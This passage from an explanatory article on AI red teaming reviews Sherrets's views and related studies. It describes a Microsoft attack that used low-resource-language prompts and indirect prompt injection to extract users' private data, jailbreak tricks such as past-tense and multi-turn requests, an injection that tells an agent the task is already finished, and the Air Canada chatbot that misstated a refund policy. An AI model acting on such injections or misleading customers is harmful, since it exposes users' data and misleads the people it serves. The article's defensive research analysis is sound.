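The guide's list of attacks includes data poisoning, in which someone slips harmful examples into a model's training data. Thacker had said in the question session that this interests bounty hunters less because an attacker has to plant a lot of data and then wait months. A HackerOne test lasts at most 30 days, so testers could inspect how a client collects its training data but could hardly carry out a real poisoning attack and see the result, a difficulty the guide does not mention.

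### Voice cloning

Sherrets also gave HackerOne an interview on AI voice cloning, which endangers people rather than AI systems. HackerOne's *Securing the Future of AI* describes the threat and refers readers to the interview. Most employees would ignore a text from an unknown number in which the "chief executive" asks for 500 gift cards, but they might not ignore a call that shows the chief executive's number if the caller has the right voice and can answer unexpected questions, which a recording could not do.

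HackerOne recommends training staff and adding voice authentication safeguards. Voice authentication needs care, since a good clone might fool a system that recognises people by their voice. A simpler check is to hang up and ring the executive back on a number the company already has.

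## What Sherrets says about testing AI, and what critics say

Sherrets has explained the views behind his advice to companies mostly in press interviews. He thinks that attacks on AI succeed only some of the time, that companies should test everything connected to a model, that testers need a feel for language more than a computing degree, and that finding a flaw is a different job from fixing it.

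### Attacks that work some of the time

"The same attack might only work one time out of 100 times," Sherrets told CSO Online. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so its answers vary between tries, as the pictures did in Snap's test. In another interview with CSO Online, Sherrets described attacks that work 10%, 30% or 80% of the time. "We don't build them; we grow them," he said of AI systems, adding that nobody knows how they work. Testers therefore have to find out how often an attack works, and under what conditions.

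As an illustration (not Sherrets's own), suppose an attack works 1% of the time and each try is independent. The chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for 10 tries, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. A tester who sees ten refusals has therefore learned very little. Even 100 refusals in a row rule out only success rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence. An attacker with a script can easily make 300 tries, so a 1% flaw is serious unless the company notices the failed attempts and blocks further ones.

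Real attackers also change their approach as they go. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts on Crucible, a free site where people try to break protected language models. Only 1.97% of the attempts worked, yet users eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they took on. These results show that a low success rate per attempt gives a system little protection, but they don't test the formula, because people learned between tries and some challenges were far harder than others.

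The best objection is that these percentages are much harder to interpret than they look. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison in which a new jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new method had 392 tries at each forbidden request and kept its most promising answer, while the older one had a single final answer. With 392 tries, a request that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once in 98% of cases.

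Chouldechova and colleagues then gave Llama 2, an open model from Meta, plain requests without any jailbreak, repeating each one 50 times with the randomness turned up. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests, not far below the 88% that an earlier study reported for its best jailbreak, though the two studies used different judges.

The judge, often another AI model, can also distort the measured failure rate. In one worked example, two systems each fail half the time, and the judge correctly classifies about 80% of the answers from each. The measured failure rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system.

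A figure like Sherrets's 30% therefore means little until the tester states the request, the settings, the number of tries and the method of judging the answers. He was giving examples in conversation, so the criticism doesn't refute him, but a client would need those details before using such a figure to choose between two products. Chouldechova and colleagues don't apply this criticism to tests meant only to show that a failure is possible, which include most of what bounty hunters submit.

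### The engine and the car

Sherrets compares an AI model to a car's engine. The rest of the car is whatever the company connects to the model, such as databases, payment systems and customer records. "What I encourage people to do is red team the entire car," he told CSO Online, because the way the parts work together can create additional flaws.

For example, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by Microsoft's red team that began with prompts in a language for which AI models have little training data. The prompts helped the team identify the application's internal functions. The team then used an indirect prompt injection to produce a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract users' private data. Someone testing the model alone could not have found this, because the functions and the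 data were elsewhere in the product.

Sherrets's own example is Air Canada's customer service chatbot. According to CSO Online, the chatbot invented a bereavement refund policy and the airline ended up in court. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), gives a somewhat different account. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother died in November 2022, asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, which Air Canada did offer. The chatbot wrongly said that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, and it linked to a page saying that they could not apply after travelling.

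Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia and is not a court, called this "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

The case supports Sherrets's point that a system can cause harm without anyone attacking it. It is weaker evidence about modern AI, because Air Canada never told the tribunal how the chatbot worked. Moffatt used the chatbot shortly before ChatGPT came out, and it may have displayed an answer that an employee had written. Still, the corrected facts suit the car analogy better than CSO Online's version does, because the chatbot and the policy page contradicted each other, and a tester would have had to read both to notice.

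Some critics think even testing the whole car is too narrow. Sherrets's analogy assumes the car has already been built, whereas *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that red teaming should begin before anyone designs the system, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, and continue until the system is retired.

DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, produced by the hacker conference and the University of Chicago, raises a more practical objection. It says that AI companies prefer to focus on systems, perhaps to protect their training secrets, and calls for better underlying models as well. Many products can share one model, so fixing the model may help all of them, while each product needs its own test. Sherrets's advice is still right for a bank or an airline that buys its model from a supplier, since it can change the rest of the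 product but not the model, though the advice is less useful to the supplier.

### Who makes a good tester

Sherrets told CSO Online that some people who test AI well have no computer science background and may know nothing about ordinary web vulnerabilities, but they have "some sort of attunement with AI systems". He described the skill as being good with natural language and having a hacker's eagerness to make things do what nobody else had thought of. Sherrets himself came to the field from political campaigns.

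Many of Snap's testers succeeded with little knowledge of AI, which supports this view. So does a 2024 contest at DEF CON, in which nearly 500 people looked for weaknesses in an AI model and its published evaluations. According to DEF CON Franklin, the top earner had never heard of model evaluations beforehand. But people who attend a hacker conference may well know a lot about computers. Microsoft's red team now includes a linguist, a psychologist and a bioweapons specialist, which is evidence that expertise from outside computing helps, not that testers can do without expertise.

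Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, argue that AI red teaming works better as a specialised branch of cyber red teaming, with existing security teams adapting to AI. Sherrets's car analogy supports their argument. The Microsoft attack began with language and ended with running code. Somebody who was only good at talking to models might have stopped after the first step, though a team can include both that person and a security specialist.

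Automation is a bigger challenge to the claim. In the Crucible data, Mulla and colleagues found that users who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. Automation worked best on tasks that required systematic searching. On some creative tasks, people who succeeded by hand were about five times faster than those who succeeded with automation.

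The comparison probably exaggerates what automation adds. Users were not randomly assigned to a method, and people who can write an attack script may already be better testers. The classification also counted any session of more than 1,000 requests as automated, so the automated group was bound to contain the most persistent users. People still chose the targets and wrote or adapted the scripts, so the comparison is between people with tools and people without them.

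Human testers and automated tools also find different attacks. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), people often miss strange-looking inputs that automated methods discover. Automated tools had not produced some human techniques on their own, such as putting a forbidden request in the past tense or spreading it over several messages. These findings date from May 2025, and AI models have improved a great deal since.

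By November 2026, HackerOne's chief executive, Sprague, was describing the human advantage differently from Sherrets. Sprague told Zorz (2026), in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, that AI was good at finding familiar kinds of bugs at scale. Sprague said people were better at judging what a flaw meant for a business and at spotting weaknesses that depend on how the business works, such as a refund process that someone could abuse. Sprague would not predict how long people would keep this advantage and expected routine findings to earn less.

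Sherrets is still right that outsiders can contribute, since understanding a refund process doesn't take a computing degree. But AI models can now reword prompts in bulk until one works, so a feel for language alone is probably worth less to a client than it was when Snap ran its first exercise.

Sprague cites a 26% rise in payouts to researchers in the first half of 2026, compared with a year earlier, as evidence that human hackers are still valuable. But those researchers may use AI, so the figure doesn't measure what people add by themselves. Sprague (2026), in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, makes the better argument that people who all hunt for bugs with the same models will share the same blind spots. Other companies also still pay crowds to find flaws in AI. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*,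 reported $300,000 in prize money for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models.

### Finding a flaw and fixing it

Sherrets spoke most clearly about fixing flaws in his election interview with Enterprise Security Tech. OpenAI had said it would not let people use its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, or to create chatbots that posed as candidates or local governments. Sherrets wanted to see how well the company could enforce this. He said that testing AI with human ingenuity was one of the few tools available for AI safety, "but finding an issue and fixing the issue are very different things". He asked how well enforcement would scale if OpenAI only watched for accounts that broke the rules and banned them.

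Sherrets's question about bans is a good one, because a ban comes after somebody has misused the tool, and other accounts can still use the trick that worked. But a company can automate much of the monitoring and use what it learns from banned accounts to improve its filters. Sherrets gave no figures on how many offenders OpenAI caught or missed, so he did not show that bans fail.

He also doubted that chatbots mattered as much as targeted content. AI could now supply the tailored messages that campaigns had lacked in his day. The worry is plausible because voters have to seek out a chatbot but receive targeted emails without asking. However, Sherrets offered no evidence on whether such messages change many votes.

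He wanted transparency more than any other remedy. He said AI companies should try to digitally watermark all the images their tools generate, for example with Content Credentials, a system for recording where a file came from. He also said campaigns should disclose how and why they use generative AI, and social media companies should report on the content, targeting and activity they see.

These measures only partly address his worries. Watermarks on images do nothing about emails and other text, and the campaigns most likely to mislead voters are the least likely to disclose it. Reports from social media companies would help more, since they could show who was sending what to whom without relying on the sender's honesty. Sherrets presented transparency as a way to inform later decisions, a more modest aim than stopping abuse. He thought people usually understood a technology's role in an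 election only afterwards, as with televised debates in 1960 and targeted advertisements in 2016.

Few people in the field would dispute the general point that flaws must be fixed as well as found. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, while the product teams have the resources to deal with them. Majumdar and colleagues say that an organisation must track problems, rank them, repair them and check that the repairs cause no new ones. Without this, they write, red teaming is "merely a performative exercise". In McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity*, Sprague similarly says that the hard part is now repairing flaws before attackers can use them.

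### Does AI red teaming make systems safer?

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, objected to the term "red teaming" after the public event at DEF CON in 2023. Participants there mostly typed prompts, which CSET considered closer to stress-testing software than to hacking. It was mainly concerned that companies meant different things by the term, so the label did not show that a model was safe and secure. A law that required red teaming without defining it would leave companies free to choose an easy version.

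Sherrets's car analogy answers part of this criticism, because testing the whole system includes ordinary security. But his emphasis on language skill favours the prompting that CSET found too narrow. The field's definition also remains unsettled. Bozdemir reported in *DEF CON 33*, a post on HackerOne's blog, that the 2025 conference had moved beyond defining AI red teaming to making it repeatable. Two months after that conference, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) still found that the field "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation".

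The Hackers' Almanack is blunter, with a chapter titled "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". DEF CON Franklin argues that "a collection of great hacks has not resulted in systems being made secure". Sven Cattell, who ran the public red-teaming events at DEF CON in 2023 and 2024, explains in the same chapter that outsiders can't test a model properly when nobody has clearly documented what it is supposed to do. He wants developers to state the intended uses and restrictions first, and people who then report flaws to include statistical proof that the protections are too easy to break.

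Despite the title, Cattell agrees with Sherrets on much of this. Sherrets also tells clients to describe the threat before testing starts, and says one successful attack proves little about how often attacks will succeed. Cattell recommends programmes for reporting flaws and thinks hackers "paid with bounties" can do an amazing job. His criticism applies far more to one-off events and unclear goals than to paying outsiders.

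*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) suggests one reason why a large collection of hacks might not make a system secure. Developers can harden an AI agent by running an automated attack tool against it, saving all the prompt injections that work and retraining the agent to ignore them. The study tested this method on a small open model with two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Over 560 practice tasks, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

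The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection and then attacked both copies with three unfamiliar methods. The most successful method made the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection obey the attacker in 47.5% of the test tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other copy. The likely cause is repetition, because a tool that finds a working trick, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, can earn the same reward by using it again. Both tools included measures to encourage variety, but these were based on the text rather than the trick, and RL-Hammer could satisfy its own by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant words.

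The test had only 40 tasks, so the gap was 19 failures against 11. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) also points out that the researchers chose tasks that simple attacks had already broken. The larger collection gave a worse result in three of the four set-ups, but in two of those the difference was only one or two tasks. These results are a good reason to distrust a raw count of attacks, but they are much weaker evidence that collecting more attacks does harm.

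He and colleagues also built PIPETTE, a system that gives the attack tool an extra reward when a successful attack uses a strategy missing from its earlier ones, then retrains the agent on the more varied collection. After retraining, attackers who kept adapting over about 250 tries succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks. The small model also completed slightly more of its ordinary tasks than before (64.95%, up from 61.86%). Simpler retraining could greatly reduce ordinary performance, as when another model fell from completing 40% of its ordinary tasks to about 16%. Varied attacks can therefore help fix an agent's weaknesses, but the result also depends on how the agent is retrained.

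The study involved automated tools, so applying it to groups of people takes some guesswork. Human testers may vary their methods more, especially when a programme does not pay for duplicates. Snap removed captured flags, which made testers change targets, but they could still have captured several with one role-playing trick. Similarly, HackerOne's figure of more than 100 findings from 18 testers doesn't show how many different techniques produced them, which a client would need to know to judge how much of the system the findings covered.
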